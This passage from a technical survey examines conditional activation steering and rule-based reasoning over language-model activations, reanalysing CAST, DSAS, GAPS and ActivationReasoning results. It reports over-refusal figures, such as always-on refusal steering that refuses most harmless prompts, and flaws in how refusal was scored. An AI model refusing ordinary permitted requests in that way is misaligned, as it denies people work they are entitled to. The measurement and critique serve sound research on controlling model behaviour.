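sim(h, proj_c h) = ((c·h)²/|c|²) / (|h|·|c·h|/|c|) = |c·h| / (|h|·|c|) = |cos(h, c)|

The similarity is therefore the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, which discards the sign. If c is (1, 0), the states (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) both score 0.6, although the first points toward c and the second away from it. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to each number of the projection, which shrinks the larger ones. This changes the scores slightly, but h and −h still get the same score.

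In Hermes 2 Pro, the rule "if the prompt is harmful, refuse" fired when the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the "harmful" vector was below 0.048, which means the angle between them was more than about 87 degrees. The rule therefore treated prompts as harmful when their hidden states were least similar to that vector.

The likely explanation is that CAST subtracts μ when it extracts c but not when it tests a prompt. Suppose the average prompt has a cosine of 0.05 with c, and harmful prompts lie 0.02 below the average and harmless ones 0.02 above. Their similarities are 0.03 and 0.07, so a threshold near 0.05 separates them, with harmful prompts below it. If the average were −0.05, the similarities would be 0.07 and 0.03, and harmful prompts would be above the threshold. If it were 0, both groups would score 0.02 and no threshold could separate them. The published settings fit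 this explanation. Seven models have a harm condition, which is met above the threshold in four of them and below it in three, and the thresholds range from 0.031 to 0.558.

A condition vector defines an axis, and it has a meaning only together with a layer, a threshold and a side of that threshold. People who edit these rules can also misread the software's "smaller" setting. It means that the threshold is smaller than the similarity, so the rule fires when the similarity is above the threshold.

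*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) avoids the single vector on the grounds that merging many examples into one loses information. Its variant, K-CAST, compares a new hidden state with stored examples and uses the nearest ones to determine whether to steer. This switch proved unreliable when *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested it on spotting logical fallacies. The rule fired on 98% of tokens, making it effectively an always-on vector, and both models got worse at the task.

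### How well selective refusal works

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the share that each model refused.

| Model | Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | None | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| | Always on | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | Conditional | 90.7% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | None | 53.1% | 5.2% |
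| | Always on | 93.3% | 89.6% |
| | Conditional | 86.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | None | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| | Always on | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| | Conditional | 83.3% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, a safety-trained model, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The always-on rows help to show whether failures came from the condition or the behaviour vector. In Hermes, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98.0% with the always-on vector to 83.3% with the condition, because the condition missed some of those prompts. In another model, Danube 3, even the always-on vector raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 77.1%, so the weakness there was in the behaviour vector.

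The test was fairly easy. The harmful prompts came from the Sorry-Bench benchmark, and the training prompts were machine-written variations on prompts from the same benchmark. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions that contained little to confuse a harm detector. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that includes "illegal", "harm" and "consequences", and a model that complies with a harmful request may well use one of those words.

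*SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how far steering one behaviour disturbs others. For most behaviours, including refusal, adding CAST's switch to strong steering reduced these side effects without making the steering less effective. The switch did worse on bias, and some side effects remained in every case. Rozenfeld and colleagues consider CAST coarse-grained because users can choose only which steering vector to apply once it detects a generic kind of misuse.

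### Joining and negating conditions

An operator may want conditions narrower than "harmful". Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. To produce the training texts, they had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions to fit each category. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" for legal opinions and "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being" for health advice. For each vector, they used that category's texts as positive examples, and the other categories' texts and the original instructions as negative examples.

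A rule can join such conditions with OR:

f = 1 if sim(h, proj_hate h) > θ_hate or sim(h, proj_legal h) > θ_legal, and 0 otherwise

Each condition can use its own layer and can require a similarity either above or below its threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the hate speech condition is met when the similarity at layer 7 is above 0.029, and the legal opinion condition is met when the similarity at layer 4 is below 0.021. The program stores both results until it reaches the layers where it adds the refusal vector.

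Reversing the comparison negates a condition. The rule "If the prompt is not about health, refuse" confines a model to health questions without a list of every other subject. The negated rules also worked on categories not used in training, including gambling and financial advice. In most categories, they kept the model to its subject better than a prompt telling it to refuse everything else.

How well the rules worked depended on the subject. Lee and colleagues measured how far each category is from the others in meaning, using the average distance between numerical representations of their prompts. A model confined to hate speech, the more distant category, refused other prompts more reliably than one confined to legal opinions. This would be expected from a single threshold on a single axis. A question about inheritance tax is close to both law and finance, so its similarity probably falls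 near the threshold, where small differences in wording decide the outcome. A practical assistant will usually have a subject like law, which shares vocabulary with neighbouring subjects.

### When rules conflict

With write-back, logically equivalent rules may have different effects. If a prompt meets both conditions A and B, the single rule "if A or B, refuse" adds α·v once. The two rules "if A, refuse" and "if B, refuse" add 2α·v if the program sums their actions. Too strong a vector makes a model's output incoherent.

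Rules with different actions can interfere more seriously. When Lee and colleagues gave one model rules that pushed in opposite directions, the conditions sometimes conflicted, which made the induced refusals less effective. If two vectors of equal length are separated by an angle φ, adding both moves the hidden state along each by 1 + cos φ times the intended amount. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for "concise" and "expert" writing at one layer, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If their lengths were equal, each vector in the first pair would have 55% of its intended effect, and each in the second pair 146%. Real vectors also differ in length, so the longer one can outweigh the other.

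One way to remove the overlap is to replace the second vector with v₂ − (v₁·v₂)·v₁, where v₁ has length 1, so that adding it no longer moves the state along v₁. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends this along with limits on how far to steer, but reports that some interference remains. The paper's difficult example is warmth and sycophancy. Some training texts seem to show both traits, so subtracting one from the other removes part of what "warm" meant in those texts. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four ways of combining style vectors, including this one and adding each vector at a different layer. With all four, the styles became markedly weaker as the number of vectors grew.

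Ranking rules by priority avoids the interference by letting only one rule act. This works well when conditions are plainly true or false, but less well when they are scores with thresholds. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in a system that sends each question to a suitable language model. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both exceed the threshold of 0.5, and the question goes to the mathematics model because that rule has the higher priority. The system's classifiers work on the question rather than on hidden states, but any rules over thresholded scores can conflict in this way.

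For similarity tests, the angle between two condition vectors can show whether both conditions could ever hold at once. Liu and colleagues point out that tests with thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ can both succeed when this angle is less than arccos θ₁ + arccos θ₂. CAST's thresholds are so low that this is hardly a restriction. In Hermes 2 Pro, the conditions for hate speech and sexual content both test layer 7, with thresholds of 0.029 and 0.037, so both tests can succeed at any angle below about 176 degrees. CAST ignores the sign of the similarity, so the angle that counts is never more than 90 degrees. No choice of condition vectors could rule out a conflict at these thresholds, so a designer has to run real prompts and count how often both rules fire.

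Liu and colleagues offer several ways to settle such conflicts:

- **Exceptions.** Their software suggests changing the lower-priority condition to "science AND NOT mathematics". The two rules can then never both apply, but the tunnelling question still goes to the mathematics model, because the exception merely writes the priority into the condition.
- **Exclusive groups.** The scores in a group compete for shares that add up to 1. Each share is exp(sᵢ/κ) divided by the sum of these terms over the group, where sᵢ is the score and κ a constant that sets how sharply the highest score wins. With κ = 0.1 and a third category scoring 0.31, science gets 97% and mathematics 2%. (The paper prints 72% and 24%, which its formula does not give.) Two shares cannot both exceed one half, so a threshold of one half lets at most one rule fire.
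- **Decision trees.** The author has to write a separate branch for questions that are about both mathematics and science. Nothing is left to chance, but ten conditions allow 1,024 combinations.
- **Test cases.** The author lists sample questions with the rule that each should trigger, and the software checks them.

Exclusive groups suit a system that has to pick one model, but not safety rules. A message can be both a threat and a fraud, and in an exclusive group a high score for one would lower the score for the other. When two safety rules require different actions, always giving priority to the more cautious action is easier to defend, if the condition that triggers it has few false alarms.

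### From a switch to a dial

A threshold turns a tiny difference in score into the difference between full steering and none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, regard binary triggers and decisions about whole prompts as too inaccurate for this reason. Their method, DSAS, which first appeared in December 2025, replaces the switch with a number between 0 and 1:

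g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

h' = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

The gate g is a probe with its own weights w and constant b at each layer, and T stands for any steering method. If T adds the vector λ·v, the second line becomes h' = h + g(h)·λ·v. This is CAST's update with a fraction in place of the 0 or 1, so a gate of 0.49 adds 49% of the vector. DSAS also computes the gate for every token at every steered layer, whereas CAST tests the prompt once.

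Training uses three small sets of texts. To reduce toxic language, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences as the source to steer away from, 32 non-toxic ones as the target to steer towards, and another 32 non-toxic ones as a control that steering should leave unchanged. The source and target sets determine T, and the gate learns to distinguish source from control. The target and control sets need to be separate when the target is narrow. In one demonstration, the source sentences were about bananas and the targets were refusals. A gate trained to distinguish bananas from refusals could also have steered a sentence about cats, so the control set included sentences such as one giving the scientific name of the domestic cat.

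Each gate learns from the average hidden state of each sentence, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. Hidden states have far more dimensions than there are sentences (64), so a classifier could separate toxic from harmless sentences by chance. DSAS therefore first reduces each average to five principal components. Averaging also shrinks the difference between toxic and harmless text, so DSAS needs a strength λ well above 1 to have its full effect. In Gemma 2, clearly toxic and clearly harmless tokens were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages for toxic and harmless sentences.

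The gates at later layers read states that earlier layers have already steered. A state that has moved away from toxicity gets a lower gate value and a smaller push, so the write-back tends to damp itself, whereas the toy rules kept triggering each other. In another version, the gates and the steering operation are trained together, with a penalty for any change to the control sentences. Without this penalty, the gates rose to nearly 1 for every input, and the method reverted to always-on steering.

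The next table shows the share of toxic continuations on a set of difficult prompts. Each figure is the lowest a method reached without raising perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering the model's score on a broad knowledge test by more than 3%. LinEAS, a steering method, learns to rescale and shift each number in the hidden state.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
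|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Steering vector, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Steering vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, always on | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

DSAS clearly improves on always-on steering. Its advantage over CAST is less consistent, since CAST beats LinEAS with DSAS on the larger Qwen model. It is unclear whether the advantage comes from grading, because the two methods also differ in how they detect toxicity and how often they check for it.

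Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, compared the two kinds of gate more closely and found that grading made no clear difference. They ran both token by token, at the same layer and with the same vector, under the same limits on lost capability. On Gemma 3, toxicity fell from 6.5% to 3.7% with CAST and 3.5% with DSAS. On Qwen 3, it fell from 6.4% to 3.6% with CAST and 4.1% with DSAS. When the task was to keep a concept such as "church" out of the text, each method again did better on one of the two models.

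### Finer switches

Fereidouni and colleagues got a much larger improvement by choosing which numbers in the hidden state to change. Their method, GAPS, gives each number two switches. The first is fixed in advance and is on only if that number reliably separates toxic from harmless examples. The second depends on the current token and is on only if the number's present value is more probable for toxic text than for harmless text, assuming that the values for each kind of text follow a bell curve. GAPS combined with DSAS cut toxicity to 0.5% on Gemma 3 and 2.3% on Qwen 3, where GAPS combined with CAST did slightly better at 2.1%. Because these switches are also either on or off, being unable to select individual numbers seems to have been a bigger limitation than being unable to vary the strength of the change.

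The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that could each steer the same fixed share of tokens. All used the same vector, built from SAE features (though simple baselines can rival such vectors). One of the paper's switches steers the tokens furthest from the wanted behaviour. Another, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short, and raises the probability of steering the next token when the shortfall lasts. For eliciting fear or sadness, steering about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them. In a test of toxicity reduction on ordinary instructions, steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, steering a random half raised it to 30.2, and steering a half chosen by CLABS raised it to 23.9.

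CLABS is a feedback loop, since each push changes the score that determines the next one. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop settles if the settings stay within certain bounds and the model responds linearly to steering. The proof covers this linear approximation, not the language model itself.

### What grading costs in readability

CAST's record of a run can be as short as one score, one threshold and one verdict per condition. DSAS produces a strength for every token at every steered layer, which comes to 15,000 numbers for a 500-token answer in a model with 30 steered layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues condense these by averaging over layers and colouring each token by its strength. On the banana prompts, the strengths were highest on the prompt and at points where the model might have talked about bananas. Such a map is better than a single yes or no for finding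 out what happened in a particular answer.

Graded gates are less useful for deciding beforehand what should happen. "Refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for legal advice" has one meaning when each condition is either true or false. If both gates are at 0.5, "or" could mean the larger value, 0.5, or the sum, 1, and the model would behave differently depending on the choice. Some actions are also hard to apply by degrees. A model can be a little less rude, but adding half a refusal vector does not produce half a refusal. The model starts refusing at some threshold that the rule does not specify.

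Failures are also harder to notice when a gate varies the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. If a DSAS gate cannot detect its concept, it stays near 0.5 and steers all text at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method then falls back on ordinary steering. For an auditor, however, it means that a rule labelled "when the text is toxic" also acts on harmless text.

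CAST's rules are also less readable than they look. The condition is written as "if harmful", but the test that runs is "if the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048", and nobody can tell from those figures which prompts will trigger it. Because the rule is either on or off, an auditor can still check the boundary on one side of which the network runs unchanged. A graded rule could keep such a boundary by leaving the activations unchanged below a written threshold and increasing the strength of the change above it. But grading added little in the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, so a plain switch seems the better starting point for any rule that people have to approve in advance.

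## Chaining rules to draw conclusions from activations

GAVEL and CAST go straight from a condition to an action. Neither can use one rule's conclusion in the next rule's condition, as forward chaining did in the light bulb example. Chaining rules over activations could yield a proposition that has no feature in the network, provided that a rule builds it from propositions that do. It would also record which rule produced each conclusion and from which facts, so that a person could trace a wrong answer back to the step that caused it.

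Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) built the main system of this kind, AR, which they describe in *ActivationReasoning*. They attached it to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. AR reads the hidden states after layer 23 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma, using SAEs that other groups had already trained.

### Concepts, scores and thresholds

A concept in AR consists of a name, such as "Bridge", a representation that turns SAE features into a score, and a threshold τ. A person can pick the features by hand, but AR normally finds them from texts in which someone has labelled the tokens that express the concept. For the two simpler representations, it compares each feature's average value l on those tokens with its average on all the others:

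E[l | concept present] − E[l | concept absent]

- The single-feature representation keeps the feature with the largest difference and uses its value as the score.
- The multi-feature representation keeps the k features with the largest differences and takes a weighted average. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and feature values of 2, 1 and 0, the score is 1.3.
- The decision tree learns a series of yes-or-no tests on feature values and returns a probability that the concept is present. A tree for "hate" might require features for slurs and for demeaning stereotypes, and make an exception for educational text.

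AR sets τ to the value that gives the best balanced accuracy on the labelled tokens. (Without labels, it defaults to 0.) It then computes how far each concept c exceeds its threshold, both at each token t and over the whole text:

A_local[c, t] = max(a(c, t) − τ_c, 0)

A_global[c] = max(mean of a(c, t) over all tokens − τ_c, 0)

where a is the score. The first suits concepts tied to particular words, and the second suits something like sarcasm, which no single word expresses. Any value above zero becomes a true proposition, and forward chaining starts from those.

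### From three concepts to a bridge

The running example in the paper is the rule "Bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge". It is meant for an SAE that has no feature for that particular bridge, unlike the one Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet. Here it is with made-up numbers:

| Concept | Score | Threshold | Excess | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | True |
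| San Francisco | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | True |
| USA | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | True |

The first pass adds "Golden Gate Bridge". If a second rule is that the Golden Gate Bridge is a tourist attraction, the second pass adds "tourist attraction", and the third adds nothing. If USA had scored 0.29, its excess would have been max(−0.01, 0) = 0, and the rules would have produced neither conclusion, however high the other two scores were. The trace would at least show which premise was missing.

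Adding the rule "San Francisco → USA" can repair this, since San Francisco is in the USA. The rule supplies the missing premise on the first pass, and the two conclusions follow on the second and third. But it also spreads mistakes, because when San Francisco is falsely detected, the rule now produces a false USA as well. The original rule's main fault is that a text about San Francisco's other famous bridge, the Bay Bridge, meets the same three conditions, and no threshold can fix that.

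A rule can also fail to fire because its concepts appear at different positions in the text. In the sentence that Helff and colleagues use, the three concepts score highly on different words, but the paper's formal account applies the rules to each token separately, so the rule fires only if all three concepts pass their thresholds at the same token. This may happen, since the hidden state at "USA" also depends on earlier words, but it isn't guaranteed. The score for the whole text avoids this problem, but because it is an average, a concept that shows up on only one word can fall below its threshold.

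Chaining in AR cannot run forever, unlike the two toy rules that kept undoing each other, because AR draws all its conclusions in a table outside the network before it changes the hidden state. AR only adds propositions to this table and never removes them.

### Writing a conclusion back

To push the model towards a concept, AR adds the SAE decoder's directions for that concept's features:

h' = h + α · (W_dec[r_c] × w) · ‖h‖ / ‖W_dec[r_c]‖

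Here W_dec[r_c] stands for those directions, w for their weights, and ‖·‖ for length. With a single feature, the added vector is α times as long as the hidden state h, so α = 0.4 makes it 40% as long.

The formula has no decoder direction to add for a concept that exists only as the conclusion of a rule. If the SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a person has to supply the direction. In the experiments, Helff and colleagues chose decoder directions for the answers "True" and "False" by hand, and averaged ten directions for the name of each country.

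The required strength, α, varied widely. For Gemma on the ProverQA benchmark, it was 10. Adding a vector ten times as long as the hidden state leaves the result within 6 degrees of the answer's direction, wherever the state pointed before, so AR practically replaces the state at that strength.

### Who supplies the premises

PrOntoQA is a set of true-or-false puzzles about made-up creatures, which a model cannot solve from general knowledge. In one puzzle, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. Concluding that Alex is not fast takes five steps, and the puzzle mixes the statements needed for them with irrelevant ones. Helff and colleagues used 500 puzzles to find the concepts and tested AR on 2,000 new ones for each number of steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

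| Set-up | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| The same, given the rules as structured text | 49.3 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| The same, reasoning in writing, best of four by vote | 92.4 | 83.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 97.3 | 74.4 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with AR | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

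Gemma with AR scored 93.5% at every depth. These scores are striking for such small models, but the comparison is uneven. The other models get the puzzle in English, while AR's solver gets it already translated into rules such as "zumpus → ¬fast", along with the facts about Alex. AR's language model gets only the query. Since the solver already has every premise it needs, the activations only have to supply what the question is about. A hand-picked vector for "True" or "False" then passes the solver's answer to the language model, which outputs it as a word.

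The flat scores fit this reading, because a solver that already has the rules makes no more mistakes at five steps than at one. If AR instead had to detect each rule in the activations, and got each one right 95% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 95% at one step to 77% at five.

Helff and colleagues tested whether access to the rules explains the gain by giving the instruction-tuned models the same rules as text. Accuracy was close to chance, which shows that tidier premises do not help a model that has to answer immediately. But the model in that test had no solver, so the result is weak evidence about whether reading activations helps. A solver that takes the query from the text would be a better comparison. PrOntoQA's queries follow a few fixed patterns that a short program could parse, and each can be proved or disproved, so forward chaining would answer them all correctly. The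 solver can therefore account for the entire gain on this benchmark, and sending its answer through the network lowers accuracy by about 5 points with Llama and 6.5 with Gemma.

Systems that have to do their own translation of the puzzles are less accurate. In Pan and colleagues' test on PrOntoQA, Logic-LM with GPT-4 scored 83.2% without its error-correction step, while GPT-4 reasoning in writing scored 98.8%. Smaller models often failed at the translation. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, a 2023 paper on solver-based systems, reports translation success rates of 0.4%, 40.8% and 77.8% for three open models with 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4o wrote its own Python solver code for He and Wang's logic-grid puzzles, accuracy dropped from 100% on the smallest puzzles to 12.5% on the largest.

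AR's accuracy depends far more on the settings of its link to the network than on the number of reasoning steps. With Gemma, one-step accuracy was 32.7% at α = 0.2, 93.6% at 0.4 and 34.4% at 0.6. The two lower figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the model often produced neither "True" nor "False". Cutting the number of features per concept from seven to three reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 38.1%. At every setting, the results for one and five steps differed by less than 2 percentage points. Helff and colleagues call the performance stable across a broad range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The paper is also inconsistent about the settings needed to reproduce them. Its description of the set-up gives seven features per token and two per concept, while its table of settings gives the reverse.

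### Problems in ordinary English

ProverQA uses more natural language. It has 1,500 problems at three levels of difficulty, and the task in each is to judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In one problem, the premises are that Snuggles the cat is a good tracker and that any cat that is a good tracker helps its owner. The statement to judge is that Snuggles does not help her owner.

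| Set-up | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 43.6 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 81.0 | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with AR | 92.8 | 91.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B with AR | 94.0 | 91.4 | 69.6 |

The solver again receives the premises in symbols, including the fact good_tracker(Snuggles). According to *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), ProverQA provides reasoning chains in both symbolic form and English, so translations were readily available. Helff and colleagues also built the list of concepts by extracting all the propositions from the dataset, so AR had a concept for every statement.

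Accuracy falls to about 70% on the hard problems, which is surprising because a solver does the reasoning. The paper does not explain the drop. One possible cause is that forward chaining runs only from conditions to conclusions. For example, if Kian gets a reward whenever he helps with the hunt, and he gets no reward, then he did not help. Forward chaining never draws this conclusion, so the system would answer "uncertain". Another possible cause is the answer "uncertain", which in Llama needed a vector eight times as strong as those for "True" and "False".

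The baselines in the paper also understate what language models could do. Helff and colleagues report 74.8% for Llama 3.1 70B on the easy problems, but *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports 92.0% for the same model with no examples in the prompt and 96.1% with eight. Different prompts probably explain the difference. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) found that Qwen3 8B, a model no bigger than the ones AR used, had answer accuracy close to its ceiling on the easy and medium problems.

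The same paper suggests that chaining is still useful for making sure proofs follow the given rules. It trains models to write proofs that a checker accepts. On easy problems with the older Qwen 2.5 7B, its method beat the best alternative by 22.5 points on whether a proof sticks to those rules. A model may thus give the right answer with a proof that breaks the rules, whereas every step of forward chaining follows from a written rule by construction.

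A solver should also help with long arguments. The released PrOntoQA puzzles stop at four or five steps, and *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) had to build a new generator to reach 64. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models that have since been superseded, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on problems with up to about 95 rules and 268 facts. Their accuracy fell as the problems grew, and it fell more sharply for queries that could be proved because the models tended to answer that no proof existed. A solver given the same rules would not have this bias.

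### When the premises come from the activations

Helff and colleagues' Rail2Country is a better test of reading activations. Each problem describes a train whose three cars have the colours of a national flag, and the model has to name the country. In the easier version, the text names the colours. In the harder version, the text implies them with comparisons such as "like a banana" or "like a tomato". The solver still receives the flags as rules, but AR has to find the train's colours in the hidden states.

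The concepts came from 300 training problems that name the colours, so the similes tested whether the concepts carry over to indirect descriptions. Ordinary SAE features detected none of the colours expressed as similes. AR's multi-feature concepts detected most of them, although Gemma recognised "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time. The next table compares how often AR detected the colours with how often the model then named the right country.

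| Model with AR | Named colours: detected | Named colours: correct country | Similes: detected | Similes: correct country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 74.7% | 93.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93.7% | 91.2% | 86.0% |

With Llama and named colours, AR made no detection errors, but a quarter of the answers were wrong. Llama named Austria correctly 25% of the time without AR and never with it, and its score for Spain fell from 100% to 35%. Gemma got both countries right every time with the same rules, so the write-back in Llama is probably the cause. The trace makes this diagnosis possible by showing that AR reached the correct conclusion even when Llama's answer was wrong.

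The flag rules are incomplete as printed. The rules for France ("blue AND white AND red") and the Netherlands ("red AND white AND blue") are the same condition, because AND ignores order. A train in those colours also satisfies the rules for Austria (red and white), Argentina (blue and white) and Mongolia (red and blue). With Gemma, AR still got at least 95% on all five flags, so the software must keep track of the order in a way the published rules don't show.

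GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 82.7% with named colours and 69.0% with similes. AR beat both scores with Gemma but not with Llama. When the instruction-tuned Llama reasoned in writing and voted over four attempts, it scored 91.3% and 83.7%, well ahead of AR on the same model. AR's advantage over written reasoning is speed, as it took 0.37 seconds per problem on this task, compared with 1.65 for a single written attempt and 0.11 for the plain model.

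The last experiment covers safety and uses BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people have labelled with 14 kinds of harm. Helff and colleagues wrote rules of the form "terrorism → unsafe" and tested whether AR correctly concluded "unsafe" from Llama's hidden states. They used about 3,700 examples for training and 3,000 for testing. The figures are balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

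| Representation | All 14 kinds | Misinformation | Hate speech | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE, most active feature | 57.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| AR, one feature | 73.4 | 51.2 | 74.8 | 52.2 |
| AR, five features | 79.2 | 51.1 | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| AR, decision tree | 83.0 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 86.0 |

All three versions of AR use the same written rules, which amount to one long OR, so the rules cannot explain why the decision tree does better than the single feature. The improvement comes from the tree, whose tests are learned rather than written. Even the tree reached only 62% on misinformation, probably because whether a claim is false depends on facts about the world, which a feature for a topic or a tone does not capture. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the raw hidden states, which usually did at least as well as SAE features in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

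AR's experiments therefore don't test multi-step reasoning from premises read from activations, the combination that sets AR apart. The puzzles with long chains supply the premises to the solver, while the tasks in which AR reads its premises from activations need only one step. The Golden Gate Bridge example comes closest to combining the two, but it is an illustration without measured results.

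As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a test of that combination. Rozenfeld and colleagues list SAEs among the detectors that GAVEL could use in future, but its rules still stop after one step. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) comes closer, since it connects SAE features in a graph instead of using rules that people write. It trains its own SAE only on reasoning prompts, with 256 features of which 13 are active at a time, and penalises features that vary together. It studies GPT-2 Medium, which is far smaller than even AR's models.

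### True, false or probable

AR converts its graded scores to true or false before applying its rules. Suppose all thresholds are 0.5. One text scores 0.95 for Bridge, 0.90 for San Francisco and 0.48 for USA, and another scores 0.60 for all three. AR concludes "Golden Gate Bridge" only for the second text, because the first text's USA score is below the threshold. If the scores were independent probabilities, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.48 = 0.41 for the first text and 0.60³ = 0.22 for the second, so AR would be drawing the conclusion only for the text where it is less likely.

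Probabilistic logic avoids this by carrying the probabilities through the rules. In ProbLog, a widely used probabilistic logic language, programmers can attach a probability to any fact. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) defines a possible world as one way of making the uncertain facts true or false, together with everything that follows from it by the rules. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds. Rules can have probabilities too, and *Exploring Structures of Inferential Mechanisms through Simplistic Digital Circuits* (2025) explains that `0.3 :: b :- a` means b has a probability of 0.3 when a is true. Giving the bridge rule a probability of 0.8, to allow for the Bay Bridge, would lower the probability from 0.41 to 0.33.

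Adding up the probabilities of worlds gives the right answer when two premises rest on the same evidence. If we add the rule "San Francisco → USA" to the first text, the probability of USA rises to 1 − (0.52 × 0.10) = 0.948. USA is true in every world in which San Francisco is, so the correct figure is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Multiplying all three probabilities now gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.948 = 0.81, which is too low.

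Exact inference takes a lot of computation because the number of possible worlds grows quickly. Three uncertain facts make 8 possible worlds, and 20 make more than a million. ProbLog has ways to avoid listing them all, but *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes ProbLog's exact inference as computationally demanding for large knowledge bases. The approach works with neural networks when the rule set is small. In *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025), a network estimates which objects an image contains, and ProbLog uses those estimates as probabilistic facts to answer a question about the whole image.

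Someone would first have to calibrate AR's scores for each concept on labelled text, because SAE feature values are not probabilities. Helff and colleagues set the threshold for Gemma on PrOntoQA to 14 by hand, but we can't tell from a score of 15 how likely the concept is to be present. After calibration, about 70% of tokens with a score of 0.7 should express the concept. The decision trees already return probabilities, though these would also need checking on new text.

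Helff and colleagues acknowledge that AR handles only true-or-false propositions and suggest connecting it to a probabilistic engine. The designer would still have to decide whether a conclusion with a probability of 0.41 should trigger an action such as refusing, but would set only one threshold, on the conclusion, instead of one on every premise.

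## Handing a calculation to an exact procedure and writing back the result

In most of its experiments, ActivationReasoning (AR) received its premises already in symbols and took little more than the subject of the question from the activations. A more tightly coupled system takes all of a program's inputs from the hidden state. It decodes the state into symbols, such as two numbers and the name of an operation, runs an ordinary program on them, and encodes the answer as a change to the hidden state, all within one forward pass (the single run through the layers that produces one token).

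Tool calls through text, like those Logic-LM makes to its solvers, take more steps. A request such as `calc(564*848)` needs a forward pass for every token, and generation pauses while the calculator runs. The transcript records the exact request and result, whereas in the stronger coupling neither appears as text unless the designer logs them.

### A question as a single vector

In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) attached Python functions to Llama 3.1 8B in this way. A function for remainders needs two numbers in the right order, with each number's digits in the right places. Dhanraj and Eliasmith represent this structure with a vector symbolic algebra, a set of operations that let one fixed-length vector hold several labelled items.

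The simplest operation is addition. Adding the vectors for 8, 4 and 2 records that all three digits are present, but 842 and 248 would give the same sum. Binding solves this by attaching each digit to its place. It uses circular convolution:

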